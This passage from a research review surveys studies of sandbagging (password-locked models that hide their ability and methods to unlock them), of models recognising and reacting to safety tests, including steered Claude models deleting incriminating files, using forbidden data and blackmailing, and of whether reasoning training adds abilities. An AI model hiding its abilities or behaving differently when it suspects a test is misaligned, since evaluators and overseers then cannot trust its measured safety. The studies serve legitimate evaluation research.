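| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Le and colleagues describe the locked scores as near chance, but at least some models must have scored lower. The gap in Qwen2.5 32B was 98 percentage points, so its locked score was at most 2 per cent.

The results in the last column depend on where zero lies between the locked and honest values. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the typical coordinate was −28 without the password and 68 with it. When Le and colleagues moved the coordinate gradually from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed at the locked level, rose steeply about 61 per cent of the way along, at a coordinate of roughly 31, and then levelled off. Zero is 29 per cent of the way along, before the rise, so setting the coordinate to zero usually left this model locked.

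They argue that the same threshold explains why additive steering had failed. A threshold can explain why too small a push fails, but not why addition fails in general, since adding 96 to the coordinate would take a typical locked activation from −28 to 68. The choice of layers, which Le and colleagues made by a systematic search, also mattered a great deal. In Llama 3 8B, editing all the candidate layers recovered only 45 per cent of the gap. The steep rise does not show that the lock is a two-position switch, because the log-odds account of steering predicts a steep rise from a smooth internal change.

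The control with random directions is more conclusive. Setting the coordinate along a random direction recovered at most 1 per cent of the gap in any of the eleven models, and adding noise to the weights recovered at most 3 per cent. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore not enough to restore the locked ability.

Le and colleagues also tested grafting on the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered 99 per cent of the gap in one Mistral 7B model and 94 per cent in another, but only 44 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The architecture alone can't explain the lower figure, because grafting recovered 99 per cent in the Gemma 2 9B model that Le and colleagues had locked themselves. The two locks differed in their training and in the questions used, and either difference might matter.

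For code, grafting recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three models that specialise in programming. In Qwen3 4B, a general model, it recovered 39 per cent but also lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points when the password was present, so it did some damage to the model.

### Locks that a fixed edit cannot open

Tan and colleagues propose a causal model that explains why the choice of layer matters. In their account, early layers add a signal to sandbag along one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer uses that signal to choose an answer. An edit fails if it comes so early that later layers add the signal again, or so late that the model has already chosen a letter.

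They tested this in 33 models with locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Setting the coordinate at a single layer recovered at least 70 per cent of the gap in 28 of them. In one of the failures, a Qwen model, the signal was still arriving at layer 26, but the model had begun to choose its answer letter at about layer 24. No single layer therefore had the whole signal before the choice began, and editing the best one recovered 44 per cent of the gap. Editing all the layers in the upper part of the network recovered 95 per cent.

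Circuit breaking makes a lock much harder to open. Researchers first train an ordinary password lock, then train the model again so that its activations throughout the middle layers move far from their original values whenever the password is absent. If someone corrects the activations at one layer, the next layer disturbs them again.

Grafting failed on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, with a recovery of −11 per cent, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent. The models still had the ability, since their accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the original level. Failed fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, even when the same procedure has worked on many other networks.

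A multiple-choice score can overstate how much of an ability has returned. When Le and colleagues looked only at the model's scores for the answer letters, grafting recovered 89 per cent of the gap in the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, so that model at first seemed to be an exception. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35 per cent once they counted only coherent answers.

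Tan and colleagues did restore their circuit-broken models completely, by copying what the attention layers had stored for the password into a run without it. This had to work, because the calculation is then the same as if the password were in the prompt. It is more surprising that wrong passwords also worked. The real password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between two vertical bars, but "DEPLOYMENT-0000" and "GALVANIZE-9137" also unlocked the models if they had the bars. The correct password without its bars recovered only 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. These locks seem to respond more to a type of string than to one exact string.

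### Unlocking without honest activations

Reference-grafting requires the password to record the honest activations. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent of the gap. Tan and colleagues introduced Activation Flow in September 2026. It uses a small number of correct answers in place of the honest activations.

The method starts with the locked model's activations at one layer for, say, 40 questions. For each question, it sets a target in which the correct letter scores higher than the wrong ones. It then searches for a single vector that, when added to every activation, moves the scores towards their targets. It builds this vector in small steps, recalculating each time how the scores respond. The most successful version uses only the five directions that affect the scores most. Finally, as the model answers new questions,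 the method sets the activation's coordinate along the resulting direction to the value it found.

Using 40 labelled questions, the graft raised the average accuracy of the six locked models from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on the same questions raised it to 0.88, and the models scored 0.92 in their honest condition. In Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning trained about 10 million numbers, while the graft needed 3,584.

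A version that matched the targets exactly got 92 per cent of the labelled questions right but only 61 per cent of the new ones, while the version with five directions got 84 and 85 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest that the directions with little effect on the scores are specific to the labelled questions, so using them amounts to memorising. Memorising was obvious when there was only one labelled question: one model gave that question's letter as its answer to 65 of the 100 new questions.

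The vectors from Activation Flow were almost at right angles to the ones calculated from honest activations, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. Activation Flow also unlocked two models in which the direction from honest activations failed at every layer. So a direction that unlocks a model is not necessarily the one the model uses when given the password.

### Could the training have taught the ability?

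All of these models had the ability before anyone tried to unlock them, but this does not prove that unlocking restored it. Fine-tuning on correct answers might instead have taught them a second, independent way of solving the problems, and the rise in score would look the same.

Fine-tuning on a few examples is unlikely to teach a model to program, so a model that can program afterwards probably had the ability already. But a few examples can be enough to teach a simpler task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues fine-tuned models on one demonstration of a won game of noughts and crosses, and most of the models then scored nearly 100 per cent. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in that demonstration.

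Some results from Greenblatt and colleagues are harder to explain by saying that the demonstrations taught the models the skill. Locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers became better than Llama 7B, so the demonstrations could not have been the only source of their skill. In another check, the demonstrations came from the weak model that the locked model already imitated. They were no better than the locked model's own answers, but accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training by itself seems to have weakened the lock.

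To make a weak model that would at least attempt the task, Greenblatt and colleagues had fine-tuned Pythia 1B on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems. Pythia remained weak, even though it had seen far more than one demonstration. This is an imperfect comparison with the locked model because Pythia is also a much smaller network. A better control would be a network of the same size and design that had never learned the task, like the one Jain and colleagues used when they tested whether the ability to count had survived fine-tuning.

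Steering is less likely than fine-tuning to teach the model the answers, because it makes the same edit for every question, and that edit cannot contain them all. In reference-grafting, as few as two pairs of activations were enough to find a direction that recovered 97 per cent of the gap. Le and colleagues also unlocked answers about hazardous biology with a direction calculated from primary-school science questions, which can't have taught the model the biology. Recovery was nearly as high as with a direction from the biology questions themselves, provided that the lock's training had covered both subjects.

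Another way to rule out that an intervention taught the model the ability is to switch off parts of the network, since this adds no knowledge of any subject. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer MMLU questions incorrectly. They found the attention heads whose activity had become least connected with that of the heads they normally work with, and switched them off by setting their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. In every comparison, this recovered more of the hidden accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads did on average, and accuracy under an honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. This was an easy test, however, because the models were only following an instruction to fail.

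### Do models with nothing to hide improve as well?

An auditor who doesn't have the password sees only that training has raised a score. The increase is a sign of sandbagging only if the same training leaves honest models' scores roughly unchanged. Taylor and colleagues tested this in a game in which a red team prepared five models, two of them password-locked. A blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models.

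The red team made its locks hard to notice. One model, Cedar, performed like the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tests unless it was given its password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on computer security challenges, and its password was a change in the indentation of its tool descriptions. The red team also gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team used transcripts, prompts and activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and recommended Cedar for release.

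The blue team then got permission to fine-tune the models. It mainly trained a model on a single correct transcript from the relevant test, and this exposed Cedar. It ran out of time before it could train one of the honest models or try the method on the security challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those challenges. But the honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B also gained 10 points on part of another test. Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly.

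Large gains after training can come from more than removing the lock. Training raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain came from something else. The demonstration may have shown Oak how to use its tools, which could be elicitation of a different kind, or it may have taught Oak something new. Cedar, too, always scored higher after training than with its password.

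The blue team's method of measurement probably inflated the gains. The team fine-tuned each model for many passes over the transcript and kept the version that scored highest on the test itself. If ten versions of a model each had an independent 50 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of the ten would score about 58 on average. Real versions of one model are not independent, so the effect would usually be smaller. Choosing the version on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove this bias.

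Taylor and colleagues conclude that training on demonstrations is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer who wants to know the most a model can do may not care whether a higher score after training comes from abilities that were hidden, unused or newly taught, but someone who wants to show that the model changed mode has to distinguish between them.

### Artificial locks and natural ones

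Fine-tuning easily opens most password locks, but this may be because researchers also used fine-tuning to create them, and the changes it made may have been shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. They added a lock to some networks after the networks had learned the task, and trained others with the lock from the start. The networks locked from the start could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

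Greenblatt and colleagues list other ways a naturally hidden ability might differ from one locked with a password. Whether it appears could depend on more complicated features of the context than a password. A natural network might also never show the ability by chance, so rewards would have nothing to strengthen. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the task well when given the password, which may have made good answers unusually easy to bring back.

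The direction that unlocks an ability also depends on how the ability was locked. Le and colleagues found that directions taken from models told to fail recovered almost nothing in models fine-tuned to fail. Even when a direction was transferred between models that had been trained separately with the same kind of lock, recovery was only 48 to 76 per cent. An auditor therefore could not simply build an artificial sandbagger, find its direction and apply it to a suspect model.

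Locks made by reinforcement learning are somewhat closer to the natural case, because the model learns its own way to fail from the reward alone. Le and colleagues rewarded three models for wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation, and varied the wording so that no single phrase was the trigger. Grafting still recovered 95 to 101 per cent of the gap, but these models answered with a single letter. When a model learned to sandbag in longer answers, the lock was spread over many tokens, and in three of four usable training runs no graft recovered the ability without spoiling the text.

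## Can steering make a model act as if it were not being tested?

Le and colleagues rewarded some models for failing whenever a prompt mentioned an evaluation. Other models respond to signs of a test although nobody deliberately trained them to. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. If it then behaves differently, the context has switched its behavioural mode, because its weights and abilities are the same in the test as in ordinary use. A safety test might then measure only the mode that the test triggers.

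Small oddities in a task can be enough to make a model suspect a test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes considered whether it was being tested when it was stuck. When a user told it to work with a database that nobody had set up, it wrote that this might be a test scenario. When it was given a false theorem to prove, it raised the possibility that the real task was to notice the error.

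Models' awareness of being tested already affects how much outsiders can conclude from safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that this awareness was part of the reason. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often identified them as tests. The blogger Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

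Researchers might be able to repeat a test with the model acting as if it were not being tested, by steering its activations away from a direction that represents "this is a test".

### Models trained to signal a test

Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), using a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote Python type hints (notes in code that state the type of data it handles) during tests but not in ordinary use, and it treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Hua and colleagues derived the steering directions from contrasting prompts that explicitly described the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user" and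 "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering towards ordinary use reduced the test behaviour. Leaving out type hints takes no new skill, so this looks like a clean switch of mode, although the researchers had trained in both the habit and its trigger.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that has to infer from the prompt itself whether it is being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 invented documents, a collection similar in size to the one Hua and colleagues used. The documents described a company whose X100 models add § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed talk of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the § in its answers.

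Donnelly and colleagues used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model that it was an X100. They then tried to change how often the model produced the sign, either by adding a statement about the situation to the system prompt or by steering at six layers with a vector derived from Hua and colleagues' prompts. They compared the two methods on 14 sets of prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign for four of those sets.

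| Prompts | No statement | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH reasoning problems | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat messages from real users | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

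Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors work less well than prompts. The gap is clearest on the exam questions, where a prompt plainly denying that this was an evaluation almost eliminated the sign, while steering left it in nine out of ten answers. But the vector did better on all 14 sets than a prompt stating that the model was in deployment. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be evaluated, so that statement does not rule out a test. The plain denial may also work partly because the training tied the sign to whether the model was being evaluated. A model without such training might give the denial less weight if everything else in the prompt looked like a test.

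The organism also reacts mainly to exam-like questions, which its base model often identified as test questions too. It seldom produced the sign in response to harmful requests, although the base model sometimes suspected that these were safety tests. When the model worked with tools, the sign almost never appeared, even after it was told that this was an evaluation. Most of the worrying tests of commercial models involve harmful requests or work with tools.

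Donnelly and colleagues tested whether existing methods could detect unspoken awareness from activations before the sign appeared. They measured how often a method scored a random response with the sign higher than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method had a median score of 0.717 over four sets of prompts, but was close to guessing on one of them. The vector that worked best for steering had a median of 0.485 at the same position, no better than guessing. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, which makes it hard to verify that a steered model has stopped treating the situation as a test.

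### What gives a test away

A simpler approach is to remove the signs of a test from the prompt, but this seems to become less effective as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six models with about 1 to 14 billion weights classify prompts as evaluation or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90 per cent of the reasons were about artificial-looking details or format, such as multiple-choice options. In the two largest models, this share fell to about 60 per cent, and about 35 per cent of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

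A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two models of the same family. The most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale phrases and more on the prompt as a whole.

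They then took 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations and tried to reverse the classification. Steering reversed 16 to 24 per cent of the classifications in the three smallest models and about 40 per cent in the two largest. Rewriting the prompts to remove telltale phrases reversed 47 to 60 per cent in the smallest models and 41 to 48 per cent in the largest. Using both methods reversed 63 to 78 per cent, depending on the model, which was more than either method achieved alone.

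The changes that Singh and Chaudhary call "behavioural flips" were changes in the label the model gave to a prompt. A model could label a prompt as real use and still respond exactly as before. The evidence for the trend with size also comes from a few models that are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Steering Claude before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model in 2025, measures behaviour directly. One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing seriously wrong in any of them, but in more than 80 per cent it said that it might be in a test.

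Anthropic's researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as a description of an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and a description of an ordinary conversation. The researchers steered away from each vector in turn at every token position, and repeated the experiment with two other tests.

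| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but only some led to misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features, which reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions. This control matches the ten chosen features better than the four contrast vectors, because the chosen features had the same length as the random ones, while the contrast vectors varied in length. The figure of 8 to 9 per cent is also the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength to make the effects as visible as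 possible without degrading the text.

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played a company assistant that had been leaking material and now had a chance to delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the direction associated with being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without commenting on whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have impaired its reasoning.

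Impaired reasoning explains another case less well, because the model could still recognise the rule it broke. In a longer simulated task, it had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Without steering, it did not use the data and explained why. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data to improve its results and wrote that it was violating the policy.

Across 50 such tasks, the strongest vectors increased worrying behaviour clearly more than random features did, mostly by making the model comply with harmful instructions. The model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Even with steering, it behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which, unsteered, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots.

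Results from an unsteered model give some evidence that the features matter in normal operation. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each honeypot and looked at the responses that did not mention a test. Among these responses, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The researchers stress that the prediction was weak and that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

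### Smaller effects in later models

Anthropic suspected that some of its training had taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, so it left out honeypot-like scenarios when it trained Claude Opus 4.5. The new model still mentioned tests about as often by the end of training. For the steering experiments, Anthropic used some of Hua and colleagues' prompts along with other vectors. It applied the vectors at the middle layer with a quarter of the typical activation length, which was roughly the strongest steering that did not produce strange text.

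Steering again reduced mentions of tests, but it changed behaviour less than it had in Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in the simulated tasks. Steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise probably came from disturbing the model's activations at all. Rates of research sabotage and framing someone for a crime did not change. Blackmail became slightly more common with some of the vectors, but not with random features. In tests of sycophancy and helping to deceive users, several vectors made the model behave worse and some made it behave better, but random features sometimes had effects of the same size.

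Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding knowledge of biology. It steered the model away from evaluation awareness, and separately away from refusal, while the model answered questions about laboratory work. Neither intervention changed the model's scores significantly. This suggests that the model was not holding back because the questions looked like a test, though adding or subtracting a vector also failed to open many of the artificial locks described earlier.

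*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and describes the same pattern. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

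### From a steered test to ordinary use

When steering makes a model misbehave in a test that it otherwise passes, its good behaviour depended partly on whatever the vector suppressed. The model was already capable of the bad behaviour, as with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. A score of zero misaligned actions in 100 honeypots therefore reflected more than the model's character.

The 8 per cent rate of misbehaviour depends on the chosen vector and strength, and the scenarios are still artificial, so the rate in real cases may differ. Anthropic points out that the thought of a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the result does not show that the unsteered model was strategically hiding bad intentions.

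The vector may also suppress more than the recognition of a test. A representation of fake or suspicious content could help a deployed model spot fraudulent requests, so suppressing it might make the model easier to fool. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic similarly suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and that it may also do this in real use. In that case, the steered model would be less careful than the deployed one, and the test would overstate the danger.

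thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to check. One way would be to apply the same vector to requests that the model already treats as real. If the vector removes only the impression of a test, it has little to remove there, and conduct should hardly change. If cooperation with misuse rises just as much, the vector has weakened the model's caution in general. Researchers could also steer in the opposite direction during ordinary use, to see whether the model then behaves as it does in tests.

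Continued good behaviour after steering is reassuring only if the steering stopped the model from recognising the test, and a fall in mentions of tests does not establish that. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Opus 4.6 was better than the older Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5 per cent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.5 per cent.

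Recognising a test may also have little influence on some models. Knecht and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, added remarks about testing to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed such remarks, and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered test awareness directly and found that the effects on safety differed between models in both direction and size, so a result from one model is a poor guide to what steering would reveal in another.

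### Can a model notice the steering?

Most users never steer a model, so a model that could detect steering might treat it as a sign of a test. Steering would then replace the clues it was meant to suppress with a new one.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect added vectors and name the concept each one represented, such as London. The researchers added each vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the last token of the prompt. On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the vectors and named the concept for 71.2 per cent. Before this training, it had detected only 7.9 per cent. The weakest model detected 43.3 per cent, and none of the models reported a vector in the control runs without one.

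The models learned to detect a family of directions. Gemma 2 9B usually detected vectors from other methods if they pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more). When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9 per cent of them, although the vectors were equally long. Evaluators might therefore avoid detection by choosing an unfamiliar direction, if they could find one that still had the intended effect. The vectors that represent testing are differences between averages, like those in the training data, but they represent a different kind of concept, and evaluators add them at many token positions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test whether their models would detect these vectors.

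Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five models towards a wrong answer to factual questions, and the trained versions gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

As side effects, the training raised Qwen2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 per cent without any steering, and cut Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Weakening the LoRA update by a tenth raised that score to only 33.2 per cent, with no loss of detection.

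Nobody has shown that a commercial model changes its behaviour because it notices steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite a 2025 study by Lindsey in which Claude models detected added vectors unreliably. But their own training was short, and they warn that steering may be a reliable way to test models only for a limited time. Before relying on a steered test, evaluators could add vectors for unrelated concepts and ask the model whether it notices anything. A model that reported them accurately might also notice the vector in the real test. Failure to report them would be weaker evidence that the model would miss the real vector, because a model can respond to something without mentioning it.

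## Does reasoning training add an ability or turn one on?

Steering away from the impression of being tested changed some Claude models' behaviour, but it did not significantly change Opus 4.5's scores on biology questions. Training a model to reason at length raises its scores a lot, which looks much more like a new ability than a change of mode.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out many steps before they answer. They check intermediate results, drop approaches that fail and start again. They do much better at mathematics and programming than their base models. Researchers disagree about whether the training taught the models to reason or made them use an ability they already had.

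Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Nobody shows the model a worked solution. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions that a stronger reasoning model wrote.

### What repeated sampling measures

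The usual test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and $k$ is 256, pass@k is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92 per cent. A model that fails a problem 99 per cent of the time will therefore usually solve it at least once in 256 tries. Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

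Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test before training, and training raises this to 60 per cent on seven in ten problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. The table gives the expected percentage of problems solved.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 15 | 92 |
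| After training | 42 | 70 | 70 |

When both models are allowed 256 answers per problem, the model without reasoning training can solve more of the problems. The trained model is still far more useful, because nobody wants to search through that many answers for the right one.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights against versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at $k = 128$. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with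 images, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned in other ways.

In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

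Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and, excluding one ambiguous case, for five of six in AIME. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

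Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's replies. It was as low as the base model's perplexity on the more predictable of its own replies, and they take this as evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's replies. The test covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a few important differences. Suppose that the base model assigns the same probability as the trained model to 96 per cent of the tokens in a 6,000-token reply, and a third of the trained model's probability to each of the other 240. Its perplexity is only about 4 per cent higher, but its chance of writing that exact reply is lower by a factor of $3^{240}$, which has 115 digits. The base model might still solve the problem, since many other replies would also be correct, and repeated sampling is a better way to test whether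 it can.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues infer that the model learned new patterns of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the newer Qwen3 4B and 8B models on 120 AIME problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

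| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 8B base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Here the base models caught up with the trained models at 256 attempts but did not clearly overtake them. All four scores were still rising, so more attempts might have separated them. Guessing may also favour the base model, because its answers vary more. In 16 attempts at a problem, the 4B base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, compared with 8.0 for the trained version.

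### Basins, tails and barriers

Li and Liu divide behaviour into four regions according to how easily the base model reaches it. The first two, basins and tails, lie within the model's accessible support. The table shows what each region would look like in repeated sampling and how to interpret a gain after training.

| Region | What the base model produces | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
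| Basin | Correct answers in most samples | Training made a common behaviour more stable |
| Tail | Occasional correct answers | Training made rare successes common |
| Barrier | No correct answers, because success needs a series of unlikely steps | Training or search changed how the model reaches an answer |
| Unsupported | No correct answers and nothing for training to build on | New information came from outside |

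Li and Liu count gains in a basin or a tail as elicitation, and crossing a barrier as creating a capability. On this scheme, most of the gains that Yue and colleagues observed came from the tail.

An example shows why a barrier differs from a long tail. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right once in a hundred tries. It completes all five about once in 10 billion attempts, which is too rare for any test to reveal. But if each step could be checked and the model continued only from a correct one, 300 tries per step, or 1,500 in total, would get it through all five 78 per cent of the time.

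Training could also get past the same barrier by teaching the steps separately. If the model first practised problems that needed only one of the steps, and learned to get each step right 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in 59 per cent of attempts, even though the training had never shown it a five-step solution. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts and how much help the base model is allowed. It could not solve the problem in any practical number of attempts at the whole problem, but it could with help in checking each step.

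It is hard to tell the regions apart by sampling when successes are very rare. If a base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 1.2 per cent, but it could still be one in a thousand. Under the reward formula from the cipher example, training would raise a rate of one in a thousand to 96 per cent. So a trained model may solve such a problem without having gone beyond the tail.

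### Can reinforcement learning reach further?

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they tested were too short or too simple to show what reinforcement learning can do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the view that models can discover new solutions if they train long enough on unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 on this side of the debate. ProRL argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, QuestA proposes changing the training questions, and Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones, as in the five-step example.

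Training on rewards has the same limitation on hard problems as it did with some password locks, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Many versions score each attempt by its reward minus the average for the same problem, so every score is zero if all the attempts fail. With eight attempts and a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight fail more than 99 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum arranges the training so that the model can succeed at something early on. What the model learns from this may let it occasionally solve harder problems, and those successes can then be rewarded.

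*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It reports a modest real gain in reasoning from prolonged training. But it also examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards when the most probable token was always chosen. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5 per cent, so these problems are too easy to show what training does at the edge of a model's ability.

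According to the survey, the current consensus is that the answer depends on that edge. Reinforcement learning makes the base model choose better where it already succeeds, and may bring out new behaviour near the limit of its competence. That position is reasonable but needs a clear test. The strongest evidence for a new ability would be a type of problem that the base model fails in many thousands of attempts, with good prompts and worked examples, and that the trained model regularly solves by reasoning that someone has checked. Even then, the five-step example shows that the ability might be a new combination of old steps.

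### Which choices make the difference?

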